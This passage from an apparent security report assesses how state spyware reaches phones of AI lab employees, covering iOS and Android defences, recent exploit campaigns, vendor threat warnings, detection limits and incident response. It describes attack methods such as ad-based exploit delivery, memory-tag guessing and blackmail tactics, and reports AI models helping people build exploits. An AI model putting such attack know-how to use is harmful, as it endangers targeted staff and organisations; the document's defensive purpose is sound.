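|---|---|---|
| Current model | Exploiting memory errors, because the newest chips check each access | Flaws that get past the check or do not involve memory errors |
| Prompt updates | Using n-days | Zero-days |
| Lockdown Mode or Advanced Protection | Delivering an exploit and gaining a first foothold | Flaws in the features that stay on |
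| Few apps | Delivery through an app that accepts messages or shows ads | The phone's built-in apps |
| Company management | Keeping outdated software or installing unapproved apps | Any attack that works on an approved, updated phone |

Management software also gives attackers another target, since someone who takes over its server may be able to change settings or install apps on every managed phone at once.

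Advanced Protection blocks apps from outside official stores, turns off 2G connections and restricts how Chrome speeds up web code. It also restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days. A restart would remove an implant like TriangleDB, but few people leave their everyday phone locked for that long.

### BlastDoor, the filter for incoming messages

Apple added BlastDoor to iMessage with iOS 14 in 2020. BlastDoor unpacks and decodes incoming messages, then passes on a simpler, checked version of the data. Apple wrote most of BlastDoor in Swift, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. BlastDoor runs in a sandbox with almost no access to files, the network or hardware drivers.

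An attacker who exploits a parser inside BlastDoor still has much more to do before controlling the phone, whereas one who exploited the Pixel 9's audio decoder could reach a flawed driver directly from it.

BlastDoor also makes guessing slow. The Pixel's decoder restarted within seconds of a wrong guess, but Project Zero found that BlastDoor's restart delay doubled after every crash, up to about twenty minutes. If the first delay is ten seconds, the sixteen attempts that the Pixel exploit needed on average would take about three hours, and each failure may leave a crash log.

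The BlastDoor filter protects only the code inside it. FORCEDENTRY got around it in 2021 because iOS processed supposed GIF images in a different program, and Apple later moved that work into BlastDoor. The disputed NICKNAME flaw was in imagent, which handled the data after BlastDoor had checked it.

### What Lockdown Mode switches off

BlastDoor tries to process risky data safely, while Lockdown Mode refuses much of it. The mode gives up features that most people would miss:

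- Messages blocks most attachments other than certain images, videos and audio files, and does not show link previews.
- Safari stops compiling JavaScript into machine code while a page runs, and disables some other complex web features. Some pages load slowly or do not work properly.
- FaceTime blocks calls from people whom the user has not called recently.
- Apple's services block invitations from strangers, for example to control a smart home.
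- The phone does not use 2G or automatically join unsecured Wi-Fi networks.
- While the phone is locked, it does not connect to a computer or accessory. It also refuses new configuration profiles, so an employer needs to enrol it in management software before the employee turns the mode on.

Lockdown Mode's attachment rule should block the watch-face file that delivered Triangulation, though this is an inference. Citizen Lab wrote in September 2023 that Apple's security team had confirmed that Lockdown Mode blocks BLASTPASS, which arrived as a Wallet pass. The rule would help less against a flaw in an ordinary image format, because it still lets images through.

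Third-party messaging apps are a larger gap. Lockdown Mode restricts web pages that open inside them, but each app still processes incoming pictures and calls in its own way. Even with Lockdown Mode on, each messaging app an employee installs gives strangers another way to send data to the phone.

### How tagged memory catches an attack

Many exploits make a program read or write memory it should not touch. Memory tagging lets the processor check for this. When a program reserves a block of memory, the system gives the block a tag, a number from 0 to 15, and puts the same tag in the address the program uses. The processor compares the two tags at every access and stops the program if they differ.

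Suppose a parser reserves a block with tag 3 for a picture, and the next block has tag 9. A malformed file makes the parser write past the end of the first block. The address still carries tag 3, so the processor blocks the write when it reaches the second block. Tags also catch programs that use memory they have already released, as in the NICKNAME flaw. The system changes the memory's tag before reusing it, so the old address no longer matches.

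Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, from September 2025, describes how the company built this into the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The protection is always on and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. It has three parts:

1. Apple's memory allocators, the code that hands out memory, keep different types of data in separate areas. This limits what an attacker can overwrite, but allocators can only separate whole pages of 16 kilobytes.
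2. Tags protect the smaller blocks within those areas. The processor checks them before an access takes effect. Some other systems can report a mismatch afterwards, which gives an attacker a brief opportunity.
3. Further measures keep the tags secret, because an attacker who knows a tag can forge a matching address.

The third part is difficult because processors predict which instructions come next and run them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but small differences in timing can still reveal data. According to Apple, researchers used such differences to bypass memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones. Google offers tagging to users who opt in, and Apple argues that tagging's weaker integration with Android limits the benefit. Apple is a competitor, but the published attacks on the Pixel support part of its argument.

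An attacker who can't learn a tag has to guess it. One guess is right about one time in 16, and two in a row are both right about one time in 256. A wrong guess crashes the program, and iOS logs the event.

### What Apple's tests found, and what got through

Apple's own attack team tried to break the system from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. The team took exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones and tried to make them work again. Apple presents results for six of these chains, each of which failed at one or more steps. The team could not rebuild any of the chains by replacing the blocked flaws with others.

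Old exploit chains are an easy test because their developers had no reason to plan for memory tags. Apple therefore also examined the recent flaws that seemed most likely to remain exploitable. A few did, such as overflows within a single block of memory. If one block holds both a person's name and a setting that grants access, an overlong name can overwrite the setting without leaving the block, so the tag still matches. Apple says such flaws are extremely rare and seldom sufficient for a full attack.

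The results are impressive, but Apple chose and graded the tests itself. In spring 2026, the security company Calif produced a partial counterexample by building a kernel exploit for a Mac with Apple's M5 chip, which has the same protection. Bruce Dang of Calif found two flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit that used both by 1 May. The exploit changed the kernel's data without making it run new code. Calif described it as the first public exploit of its kind against macOS on this hardware, and withheld the technical details until Apple could fix the flaws.

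The exploit started from a program already running on the Mac under an ordinary user account and ended with full administrative control. A zero-click attack on an iPhone would first have to get in through a message and escape a sandbox, and might face the tag checks at both stages. But taking over the kernel is one of the hardest parts of an exploit chain, and a small team did it in a week.

Memory tags also do nothing against some kinds of attack. An attacker might bypass them with a hardware feature like the one the Triangulation attackers used, but would first need to get far enough into the phone to use it, and tags make those earlier steps harder.

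Two practical limits matter more to an employer. Older iPhones have Apple's improved allocators but not the memory tags, so a company that keeps phones for four years will have some phones without them until about 2029. The tags also protect messaging and social media apps, which Apple identifies as likely entry points, only if the makers of those apps adopt them.

### Attacks that failed on updated phones

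The best recent evidence for prompt updates comes from the phone campaign of the Russian group APT29, on which the French security company Sekoia reported in November 2026. As Antoniuk describes, the attackers had three methods:

| Vulnerable software | What the attackers could steal |
|---|---|
| iPhones with iOS 16 | Cookies from browsers and apps, which may open online accounts |
| iPhones with iOS 18.5 | Messages, emails, passwords, contacts, photos, location history, WhatsApp and Telegram data |
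| Android phones with old versions of Chrome | Browsing data, cookies and saved Wi-Fi passwords |

All three relied on flaws that Apple and Google had fixed before the campaign began, and Sekoia said none would work on a fully updated phone. The hijacked Ukrainian analytics tracker put visitors to hundreds of websites at risk, including sites linked to Ukraine's military and to drone makers. Sekoia did not establish how many phones the attackers got into.

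Lecigne's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes earlier attacks, carried out through Mongolian government websites in 2023 and 2024, that also used flaws that already had fixes. Google linked these attacks to APT29 with moderate confidence.

The choice of old exploits makes sense, because a zero-day used on hundreds of websites might soon be discovered and patched. The group could save a better exploit for a single engineer at an AI company. The campaign shows that updates protect staff from a broad operation, but it is much weaker evidence that they would stop an attack aimed at one person.

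The attack on iOS 18.5 used the DarkSword kit. Larsen, a threat researcher at Google, writes that surveillance companies and suspected state attackers had used the kit on iOS 18.4 to 18.7 since November 2025, and calls its six flaws zero-days. If they were, installing every fix for iOS 18 may not have protected a phone at first. But Apple had released iOS 26 two months before the first attack Google saw, so a phone on the newest version was already outside the kit's range. A company that lets staff stay on an older major version because it still receives security fixes gives up this advantage.

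### Attacks that failed against Lockdown Mode

Citizen Lab's *Triple Threat* (2023) describes PWNYOURHOME, a zero-click exploit that NSO Group used in 2022 to install Pegasus. For a short time, users with Lockdown Mode on received a warning when someone tried the exploit on their phone. NSO may later have found a way around the warning, but Citizen Lab had not seen the exploit succeed on any phone in Lockdown Mode.

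Those failed attempts are stronger evidence that Lockdown Mode works than the absence of known victims who had it on, because few people use it. Suppose researchers examine 50 infected iPhones, and one in a hundred people at risk has Lockdown Mode on. Even if it gave no protection, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 phones had it on.

The Coruna kit stops running when it detects Lockdown Mode, which suggests that attackers take the mode seriously. The phrase "Stops It Cold" in the headline of MacRumors' *This iOS Exploit Kit Has 23 Attacks* (2026) is accurate about the result, but the result doesn't show that Lockdown Mode would have blocked all 23 exploits. The developers may have known that the browser exploits would fail, or they may have wanted to avoid cautious people, who were more likely to have their phones examined. The owner benefits either way, but if the developers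 feared discovery, an attacker who badly wanted one particular person might go ahead.

### The Pegasus infections in Serbia

The infection of the Serbian student around the turn of 2026 shows that iMessage zero-click attacks continued despite the improvements of the previous five years. Citizen Lab did not publish details such as the phone's model, its version of iOS and whether it was in Lockdown Mode, so it is unclear what the infection shows about hardened phones.

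The version is the most important of these. Citizen Lab names iOS 18.4.1 as the fix, and that update came out before the infection, which suggests that the phone was outdated. But Citizen Lab also writes that Apple "subsequently" fixed the flaw. If the fix came after the attack, Pegasus may have worked on a phone with every available update. An outdated phone is more likely, because it is easier to use "subsequently" loosely than to give the wrong version number.

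The student was one of many targets. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reports that at least 14 people in Serbia were targets of advanced spyware in 2026, and concludes with high confidence that someone hacked Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, with Pegasus that year. The attackers evidently had an exploit that worked on several people's phones. In the report on the student, Citizen Lab urges others at risk to update their phones and turn on Lockdown Mode, which suggests it had not found that the mode failed.

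### Infection through advertisements

In October 2026, Citizen Lab and Confiant showed how attackers had infected devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera through online ads. Citizen Lab's *Exposing AdFection Executive Summary* calls this the first technical demonstration of mercenary spyware infecting real victims through ads. In Parker's terms, this kind of infection is a "half-click" attack.

Websites and apps sell much of their advertising space in split-second auctions, which broadcast information about the person who will see the ad. An Israeli company called Discover-Tech bid in these auctions on behalf of spyware makers. EconoTimes' *Citizen Lab Links Discover-Tech Ads to Candiru Spyware Attacks* (2026) reports that when an ad appeared, code in it contacted Discover-Tech's server, which apparently used the device's internet address and advertising identifier to decide whether to send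 back a script. Most people received nothing. Selected devices then contacted a server belonging to the spyware company Candiru, which checked each device before the infection, much as the Triangulation validators did.

Smalley (2026), in *Zero-click spyware infecting devices through online ads, researchers say*, reports that spyware infected the devices of at least 45 Al Jazeera journalists, but according to EconoTimes, that figure counts devices the attackers targeted, not confirmed infections.

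It is also unclear whether the devices were phones. Woollacott's *Israeli digital ad agency caught serving first in-the-wild zero-click spyware* (2026) refers to phones, but NEWSru.co.il's *Citizen Lab* (2026) and *Israel Was Inside Al Jazeera’s Computers* (2026), by the former Al Jazeera journalist Eldin, refer to employees' computers. The fuller accounts by Smalley, EconoTimes and Eldin give no software versions or security settings. So although AdFection shows that ads can deliver an exploit to a chosen person, it is poor evidence that an exploit delivered this way can defeat a hardened phone.

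Ads can infect less well-protected phones. *Hackers are turning web browsing into a spyware trap* (Sabin, 2026) describes how criminals infected the iPhone of a financial institution's employee who had only scrolled past a football ad on Instagram. The attack checked the version of iOS, chose a matching exploit and stole the employee's login details. In a related campaign, attackers bought about 630 expired domains from which nearly 8,000 legitimate websites were still loading code. Both campaigns depended on particular software versions, so the researchers who found them recommend updates.

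States have also been offered other products of this kind. CyberInsider describes leaked documents from the spyware company Intellexa about "Aladdin", a product that infects phones when their owners view an ad. States may be interested in technology companies too. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Zero-click spyware uses ads to target reporters* notes that Discover-Tech's ads appeared on networks linked to the semiconductor industry, although it calls such infections extremely unusual.

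An employer can reduce this risk by blocking ads on work phones and turning off the advertising identifier, but an attacker could still target everyone who uses the office's internet address. Lockdown Mode helps at the next step by removing browser features that the exploit may need. Google has cut Discover-Tech off from its ad exchanges, but another company could take Discover-Tech's place.

### Does AI favour the attackers?

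Calif's experiment is the most direct evidence from 2026 that AI can help defeat Apple's newest protection. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model helped find the two flaws and develop the exploit. Calif says the flaws were quick to find because they were of known types, but getting past the memory tags still required human expertise. That expertise may not remain necessary, given how quickly models improved during 2026 in Xint's tests on a Chrome flaw.

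AI has also helped less skilled attackers use exploits that others built, by writing software they need to run an operation but could not write themselves. CyberScoop reports that the server program that received files stolen with DarkSword showed clear signs that an AI model had written it, including detailed explanatory comments. Receiving files is a far simpler job than breaking into the phone.

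Memory tagging reduces the share of flaws that attackers can use, but AI increases the number they find. If tagging leaves one flaw in fifty usable and AI lets attackers find fifty times as many flaws, they have as many usable flaws as before. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Calif expects some AI-found flaws to remain usable despite even the best protections.

Apple and Google can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. They can search their own source code for flaws before release, and each fix takes a flaw away from all attackers at once. An attacker also needs a working exploit for each stage of the attack, so fixing the flaw used in any one stage breaks the chain. In the long run, this could make fully updated phones safer than they are now.

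The outlook is worse for phones with out-of-date software, because AI can help attackers work out an exploit from a published fix. An update that could once wait a few weeks may soon need to be on every phone within a day or two. Older code also contains many undiscovered flaws, and an intelligence service with good AI models may find some of them before the manufacturer does.

### From one phone to a thousand

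A risk that seems acceptable for one phone can be serious for a whole organisation. Let p be the chance that attackers infect a given phone within a year. If infections are independent, all n phones avoid infection with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The values of p below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real risk. iVerify's infection rate cannot be used for p because it is a rate per scan, not per year, and mostly reflects criminal attacks.

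| Number of phones | p = 0.1% a year | p = 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

If hardening makes each phone ten times safer, the yearly risk of at least one infection among 1,000 phones falls from 63% to 10%. Over ten years, the organisation would still have about a 63% chance of at least one infection. To keep the organisation's yearly risk at 1%, each phone's yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000.

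Infections are not really independent, because an exploit that works on one phone usually works on others with the same software. Suppose that once in fifty years, on average, an attacker with a new exploit chain targets the organisation and infects 50 of its 1,000 phones. Each phone's average risk is still 0.1% a year, but the chance of at least one infection in a given year is 2%, rather than the 63% it would be if infections were independent. Kaspersky, with several dozen infected phones, looks much more like this case. An organisation that plans for one compromised phone at a time would be unprepared for an attack that compromises dozens at once.

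The risk also varies between employees. If 20 of the 1,000 have a 2% risk each because of their access, and the other 980 have a 0.01% risk each, the chance of at least one infection is about 39%, again treating infections as independent. Making the 20 most exposed phones ten times safer reduces it to about 13%, while doing the same for the other 980 reduces it only to about 34%. If the company cannot give everyone a new phone and persuade them to accept Lockdown Mode's restrictions, it should start with those 20, provided it can identify them.

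## Warnings from vendors and phone-scanning products

An organisation with a thousand phones has to expect an infection eventually and needs a way to detect it. Kaspersky found out from odd traffic on its own Wi-Fi. The Serbian student whose phone had Pegasus learned of the attack from an Apple threat notification. Google and WhatsApp send such warnings too, but all of them go to the user, not the employer. Some organisations therefore buy mobile threat defense, software that looks for signs of compromise on their staff's phones.

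### What sets off a warning

Apple says it detects attacks solely through its own threat intelligence and investigations. It does not explain what leads to a warning, because attackers could use the explanation to avoid detection.

Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) describes how WhatsApp found the victims of Graphite, spyware made by Paragon, a company founded in Israel in 2019. A tip about a single domain name led Citizen Lab to a server whose digital certificates had unusual features, and a search of internet scans for the same features turned up 150 related certificates. Citizen Lab gave its map of Paragon's servers to Meta, WhatsApp's owner. WhatsApp then found and blocked a zero-click exploit, and on 31 January 2025 it warned the holders of about 90 accounts.

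The search for these victims began with the attackers' servers rather than a phone. A vendor can warn only the targets of operations it has discovered, so an employee who gets no warning may still have an infected phone.

Graphite is hard to find on the phone itself because it loads into legitimate apps, including WhatsApp, and leaves fewer traces than spyware that runs as a separate program. But app makers collect crash reports and other data from their apps, so Citizen Lab thinks this method also gives more companies a chance to notice the attack.

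Later in 2025, WhatsApp sent another set of warnings to fewer than 200 users about zero-click attacks that also used a flaw in Apple's software, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google has warned its users about government-backed attackers since 2012. Many of these warnings concern attempts to steal passwords, and Google sends them in batches so that attackers cannot tell which of their actions it noticed.

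Even a mild warning can matter. In February 2024, Meta told Luca Casarini, the founder of an Italian sea-rescue organisation, that a sophisticated hacker might be interested in his Facebook account, but that it did not think anyone had broken in. Graphite was on his phone ten months later. Citizen Lab thinks Meta's warning probably concerned a different surveillance tool.

### What the user learns and the employer does not

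Apple shows its warning on the iPhone's lock screen and in Settings, emails the addresses linked to the user's Apple account, and puts a banner on the account's web page. Apple never names an attacker or a country. MacRumors' *Apple Warns More Users About Mercenary Spyware Attacks* (2025) quotes a warning in which Apple also declined to say what had prompted it. WhatsApp, by contrast, named Paragon in the Graphite case.

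Amnesty International's *Apple threat notifications* (2024) calls a warning a very strong indication of targeting. Access Now, a digital rights group with a helpline for victims, compares it to a fire alarm, in that someone still has to look for the fire. According to Security Affairs' *Apple issues spyware warnings as CERT-FR confirms attacks*, the French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, says a warning means that at least one device linked to the account was targeted and may be compromised. The employee's other Apple devices therefore need checking too.

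Apple describes no way for an employer to receive a copy of a warning sent to an employee. This is reasonable, since the phone often belongs to the employee and some employers are part of the state that is doing the spying. But an employer is more likely to hear about a warning if employees use a work address for their Apple accounts. The company's mail system can then flag emails from the address Apple uses for warnings, provided the company tells staff that it does this.

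An employer can also watch for news of a new round of warnings. CERT-FR placed a public notice about Apple's warnings of 13 August 2026 above its report *Mobile phones Threat landscape since 2015* (2025). After such news, a company can ask all its staff to sign in to their Apple accounts on a computer and look for the banner. The phone is not reliable for this check, because an implant that controls its kernel could hide the alert.

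### The rounds of August and October 2026

On 13 August 2026, Apple warned users in 110 countries of spyware attacks, bringing the total since 2021 to more than 150 countries, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some recipients were in Ukraine's military. Apple did not say how many people it had warned (Kantra, 2026, *Apple warns iPhone users in 110 countries of spyware attacks*).

John Scott-Railton called the scale and geographic spread of public posts about Apple's warnings "pretty unprecedented" in Citizen Lab's *‘Unprecedented’ Number of Apple Users Received Recent Spyware Alert* (2026). Access Now received a record number of requests for help, 30–40% more than usual according to Shelter, a Ukrainian website. iVerify also saw a spike, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *In apparent spike, Apple alerts wave of users to mercenary spyware*. But some of the increase may reflect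 people noticing warnings they would once have missed in their email, because Apple had just begun showing them on the lock screen.

Apple sent another round of warnings in late October. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) takes its count from a screenshot of the notification that the researcher Costin Raiu posted. TechSpot gives 110, which is the August figure, and may have confused the two rounds. Raiu confirmed that several recipients' warnings were genuine but had found no signs of compromise in the logs by early November. One recipient, the journalist Ragıp Soylu, said it was his third warning of the year.

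### How late a warning comes

Four cases have known or approximate dates for both the attack and the warning.

| Target | Phone | Earliest known trace | Warning | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luca Casarini | Android | 23 December 2024 | WhatsApp, 31 January 2025 | 39 days |
| Giuseppe Caccia, co-founder of the same organisation | Android | 22 December 2024 | WhatsApp, 31 January 2025 | 40 days |
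| A European journalist, unnamed | iPhone | January 2025 | Apple, 29 April 2025 | 88–118 days |
| David Yambio, a refugee advocate who works with both men | iPhone | 13 June 2024 | Apple, 13 November 2024 | 153 days |

The first three were Graphite infections. In Yambio's case, Citizen Lab confirmed an attempted infection but could not identify the spyware. The dates for Casarini and Caccia come from Citizen Lab's first report. A later summary swaps them, which changes each delay by only a day.

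The real delays may have been longer. Citizen Lab warns that Android's logs are patchy and may not show the first infection. TechRadar's *Paragon spyware campaign targeting journalists disrupted by WhatsApp* reports that WhatsApp could not determine when the campaign began. Caccia's phone had traces of Graphite on seven dates, the last being the day WhatsApp warned him. The attackers may have had access to his messages for the whole 40 days.

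Part of the delay can come after the vendor has detected the attack. Apple told Citizen Lab that it had fixed the flaw used against Yambio in the first release of iOS 18, in September 2024, about two months before it warned him. Apple may have needed that time to identify the targets. It also seems to send warnings in rounds. CERT-FR counted at least four in 2025, on 5 March, 29 April, 25 June and 3 September, so someone attacked just after one round might wait two months for the next, even if Apple noticed the attack immediately.

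An employer should keep its login and network records long enough to investigate a late warning. Ninety days of records would have covered the first known trace on Caccia's phone, but not the attack on Yambio's.

### What a scan can find on an iPhone

A mobile threat defense app can check the iOS version and some settings, and look for signs of a jailbreak. If the company routes the phone's traffic through the product, it can also compare the addresses the phone contacts with a list of known malicious servers. But the iOS sandbox prevents the app from inspecting most of the phone.

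Some products get around this by asking the user to share files that iOS has created. These include crash logs and a diagnostic archive, intended for Apple's engineers, that lists running programs and recent system events. iVerify found the disputed NICKNAME crashes in such logs. The files can reveal an attack that caused a fault or left an odd program running, but they contain only what iOS recorded and has not yet overwritten.

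The Mobile Verification Toolkit, developed by Amnesty International's Security Lab, runs on a computer and searches a phone's backup for published indicators such as attackers' domain names. Kaspersky's analysts found the BackupAgent process in the toolkit's timelines. However, someone has to make the backup and know what a normal timeline looks like.

| Method | What it examines | Main weakness |
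|---|---|---|
| Scanning app | Settings, iOS version, sometimes web addresses | Cannot see the kernel or other apps' memory |
| Crash logs and diagnostic files | Faults, running programs, system events | Iffy evidence of intent; logs may be missing |
| Backup forensics | Older records of program and message activity | Needs an expert; attackers may have deleted records |
| Network monitoring | Connections to outside servers | Misses traffic that bypasses the company's network |

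Detecting an attack can take expertise, as it did with Yambio's iPhone. Citizen Lab found that an Apple account process on the phone had behaved in a way that made no sense, and Apple confirmed that this matched an attack it had already investigated. Citizen Lab found no indicators of Pegasus, Triangulation or several other known kinds of spyware, so a product that only checked for known indicators would have reported the phone as clean.

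Access Now adds that leading spyware companies test their products against popular detection tools before selling them. It also warns that a scanning company gains a detailed picture of the user's life, so an employer that uses one has to trust another company. Freedom of the Press Foundation, however, suggests iVerify for finding common malware and some advanced kinds.

A security team could have identified the infected European journalist's iPhone from network records before Apple's warning, if the phone had used a network the team monitored. Citizen Lab reported that the phone's logs contained requests to a server whose certificate had the odd features the group had found. It published its search pattern for these certificates in March 2025, when the server was still online. The team could have used the pattern to find the server's address, then searched its stored records for phones that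 had contacted it.

### What the published rates measure

A buyer would want to know what share of infected phones a product catches and what share of healthy phones it wrongly flags. No seller appears to have published either figure for state spyware. Measuring the share caught would require a set of phones that other methods had shown to be infected, and few such phones exist.

iVerify's figure of 0.7 infections per 1,000 scans of business devices is something else, the number of infections it found. If the true number were 1.4 per 1,000, the product would be missing half of them, and the published rate would look the same. In December 2024, the company reported seven Pegasus infections among 2,500 phones, or 2.8 per 1,000. Those phones belonged to people who had chosen to scan them, many of whom had reason to fear spyware. The two rates cover different people and different kinds of spyware,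 so they do not show that infections have become rarer.

The closest thing to a test in the Graphite cases is Citizen Lab's first report, which covered only three Italians whom WhatsApp had warned. The lab's analysts found traces of Graphite on two of their Android phones. They could not tell whether the third phone had escaped infection or its logs no longer held the evidence. The analysts were specialists looking for one kind of spyware on the phones of known targets, so a product that scans thousands of ordinary phones would probably do worse.

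Government requirements to use phone-scanning products cannot replace tests of how well the products detect zero-click attacks. *French Government Warns on Mobile Threat Landscape, Recommends Mobile Threat Defense* (2026), from Zimperium, which sells these products, cites new US federal rules that require them on mobile devices. The rules may be sensible, since the products also detect outdated software and ordinary malware.

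### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company scans 2,000 phones, three of which have an implant. The scanning product catches 60% of infections and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of healthy phones. These rates are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected phones | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Healthy phones | 10 | 1,987 | 1,997 |

The company can expect about two true alarms and ten false ones, so an alarm is right about 15% of the time. In general, the chance that an alarm is right is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of phones that are infected, s is the share of infections the product catches, and f is the share of healthy phones it wrongly flags. When very few phones are infected, even a low f produces more false alarms than true ones. Cutting f to 0.05% would raise the chance that an alarm is right to about 64%.

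An alarm that is right 15% of the time is still useful, because the security team now has only a dozen phones to examine closely, and each had a 1 in 667 chance of being infected before the scan. If a second test with the same error rates also flags one of them, the chance that it is infected rises to about 96%. That holds only if the second test uses different evidence, so two products that react to the same crash log count as one test.

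A clean result lowers the chance of infection from 1 in 667 to about 1 in 1,660, which should do little to reassure someone whom a state has reason to target. If half of all users warned by Apple had infected phones, one who then passed this scan would still have a 29% chance of being infected, so a security team should never use a clean scan to dismiss a warning.

### What to do after a warning

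Citizen Lab advises anyone who receives an Apple warning to presume that their phone is infected (Mascellino, 2026, *Pegasus Zero-Click Exploit Infects Serbian Student Activist's iPhone*). The steps below assume an infection. Where no source is named, the order of the steps and the judgement of their costs are this report's own.

An employee who receives a warning should tell the security team without using the phone, because the attackers may otherwise learn of the investigation, the same danger that Kaspersky's analysts faced. The employee can walk over to the security team or borrow a colleague's phone. CERT-FR (2026) similarly advises French officials to take suspicious notifications to their IT security service for a first check. To rule out a fake, the team and the employee can sign in to the employee's Apple account on a computer. Genuine warnings never ask the user to click a link,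 install an app or give a password.

This takes a few minutes, but it often depends on one person deciding to speak up. Some people do not believe the warning. Shelter reports that a Ukrainian officer at first took Apple's message for a scam. Others may fear that an examiner will read their private messages or that the company will take them off sensitive work. They may even fear becoming suspects, especially if they have heard of the Trenchant developer, whose employer had fired him over a suspected leak.

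A company should deal with these fears before anyone receives a warning. It can promise in writing not to discipline anyone for being attacked, offer a replacement phone the same day, and have an outside specialist examine the old one and report only signs of spyware. Even partial reporting is useful. If Apple warns three employees and each independently has a 50% chance of reporting it, the company has an 87.5% chance of hearing from at least one.

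To preserve the evidence, the team should make a backup and a diagnostic archive the same day, before anyone restarts or resets the phone. Infosecurity Magazine's *France Warns Apple Users of New Spyware Campaign* reports that CERT-FR asks recipients to keep Apple's email and not to alter or restart the device. TechRepublic's *Apple Warns Users in 110 Countries of Mercenary Spyware* reports that Access Now advises against erasing the device.

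Restarting a phone after a warning can destroy evidence, and some well-meant advice involves a restart. Apple's warnings recommend Lockdown Mode, but turning it on restarts the phone, as does installing an update. CERT-FR recommends restarting phones daily as a precaution, which is good advice only until a warning arrives. Leaving the phone on also has risks, since it keeps overwriting old records and an implant may still be recording. The phone should stay in an empty room until the team has copied the data.

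Copying a phone for forensic examination takes it away from the employee for some hours, and the copy contains a great deal of private information. If the phone is the employee's own, the company needs permission to examine it. The company may also need outside help. Access Now's helpline serves activists, journalists and other members of civil society, so a company should arrange a contract with a private forensic firm in advance.

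An administrator should use a clean device to end every session the employee has open, change the passwords and replace any keys that were on the phone. The employee may spend half a day logging in again. Changing the passwords on the infected phone would give the new ones to the attackers, and so might using a clean computer that syncs its saved passwords to the phone. Another common mistake is to reset the main work account but forget apps that keep their own session tokens.

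This step conflicts with the previous one because attackers can use stolen tokens while the team copies evidence. If the employee administers important systems, the team should revoke access immediately, even though this may alert the attackers. It should then search the login records for the months before the warning, since changing a password does not remove an intruder who is already inside.

The employee should replace the phone and set up the new one from scratch. A new phone costs perhaps a thousand dollars, and the employee can keep the old one as evidence. The attackers still know the phone number and Apple account and may try again, as Soylu's three warnings suggest, so the new phone needs the latest software and Lockdown Mode from the first day. In March 2026, Apple said it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode, according to TechRepublic. Apple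 can only know about attacks that someone has detected, but Lockdown Mode is still the best protection available to someone attackers have already targeted.

**Checking colleagues.** Citizen Lab recommends screening the close contacts of anyone who receives a warning. In one Italian case, Apple warned Yambio 39 days before the first known trace of Graphite on the phone of his associate Caccia. In another, WhatsApp warned the editor of the news site Fanpage.it in January 2025, but his close colleague Ciro Pellegrino received no warning until Apple sent him one 88 days later. Different vendors warned different people, so a colleague who had received no warning from one vendor was still worth screening.

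Making and examining 50 backups could take a week or more of a specialist's time. The search can also miss victims if the team uses the organisation chart to choose which phones to check, since attackers may care more about whom someone talks to than whom they report to. And if the team announces the search in the company chat, anyone reading an infected phone will learn of it. But alarms are much more reliable in such a group. If one colleague in 20 has an infected phone, an alarm from the product in the example above is right about 86% of the time, compared with 15% across the whole company.

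## What a compromised phone gives an attacker at an AI lab

A state with full, undetected control of one frontier lab employee's phone can get some of what it wants from the data on the phone and from its microphone. To get the rest, it has to use the phone to get into other systems. Nobody has publicly confirmed such an infection, so the evidence comes from other victims and from how phones and logins work.

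### Location and contacts

TriangleDB could report a phone's coordinates, altitude, speed and direction of travel, according to Kaspersky. A few weeks of such data show where an employee lives, which offices and data centres they visit, and when they travel. The calendar and contacts show whom they work with.

None of this is a research secret, but it helps attackers choose their next target and can tell them when a laptop is unattended in a hotel room. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation RAND, notes that capable attackers are already set up to access devices left in hotels.

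### Conversations, chat and email

An OpenAI engineer allegedly hid a recorder in a conference room, and the case suggests what a microphone at a lab might pick up. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says meetings in that room often covered unpublished research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. The engineer was not authorized to attend them. Staff found the recorder behind a television about two days after he allegedly installed it.

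An executive could carry an infected phone into the same meeting room every day, then to other meetings and home. The sound would often be muffled, because people keep phones in pockets and bags, but speech-recognition software can turn many hours of recordings into searchable text.

An attacker can use the work chat app on a compromised phone to fetch years of old messages from the company's server, as well as read those stored on the phone. One infected phone therefore exposes what colleagues wrote, even if their own phones are clean. OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on the chat service Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The company says it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

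An attacker can also learn how a lab protects itself by reading the chat and email on the phone, without breaking into anything else. Messages can show who is on call at night, which alerts staff have learned to ignore, and who can approve an exception to the rules.

### Blackmail and impersonation

A phone may hold evidence of an affair, a debt, an illness or a job offer from a competitor, which an attacker could use for blackmail. Anthropic warned in a securities filing that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure its staff, as Constantin reports. Attackers can also blackmail someone without finding a secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a spy can persuade someone to break a minor rule, then reveal that the breach was serious or even criminal and threaten to report them. Messages on the phone would show who might agree to break the rule. But victims of blackmail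 learn that someone is spying on them, and may end the operation by going to the security team.

Impersonation is less likely to alert the phone's owner. The hackers who posed as an Anthropic employee in October 2026 did so from outside. Someone who controls an employee's phone can write from the real account, so the recipient has no misspelled address to notice. They can also join an existing conversation and imitate the employee's style. The attacker might ask a colleague for a document, or for access to a system the employee isn't authorized to use.

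### How the phone opens other accounts

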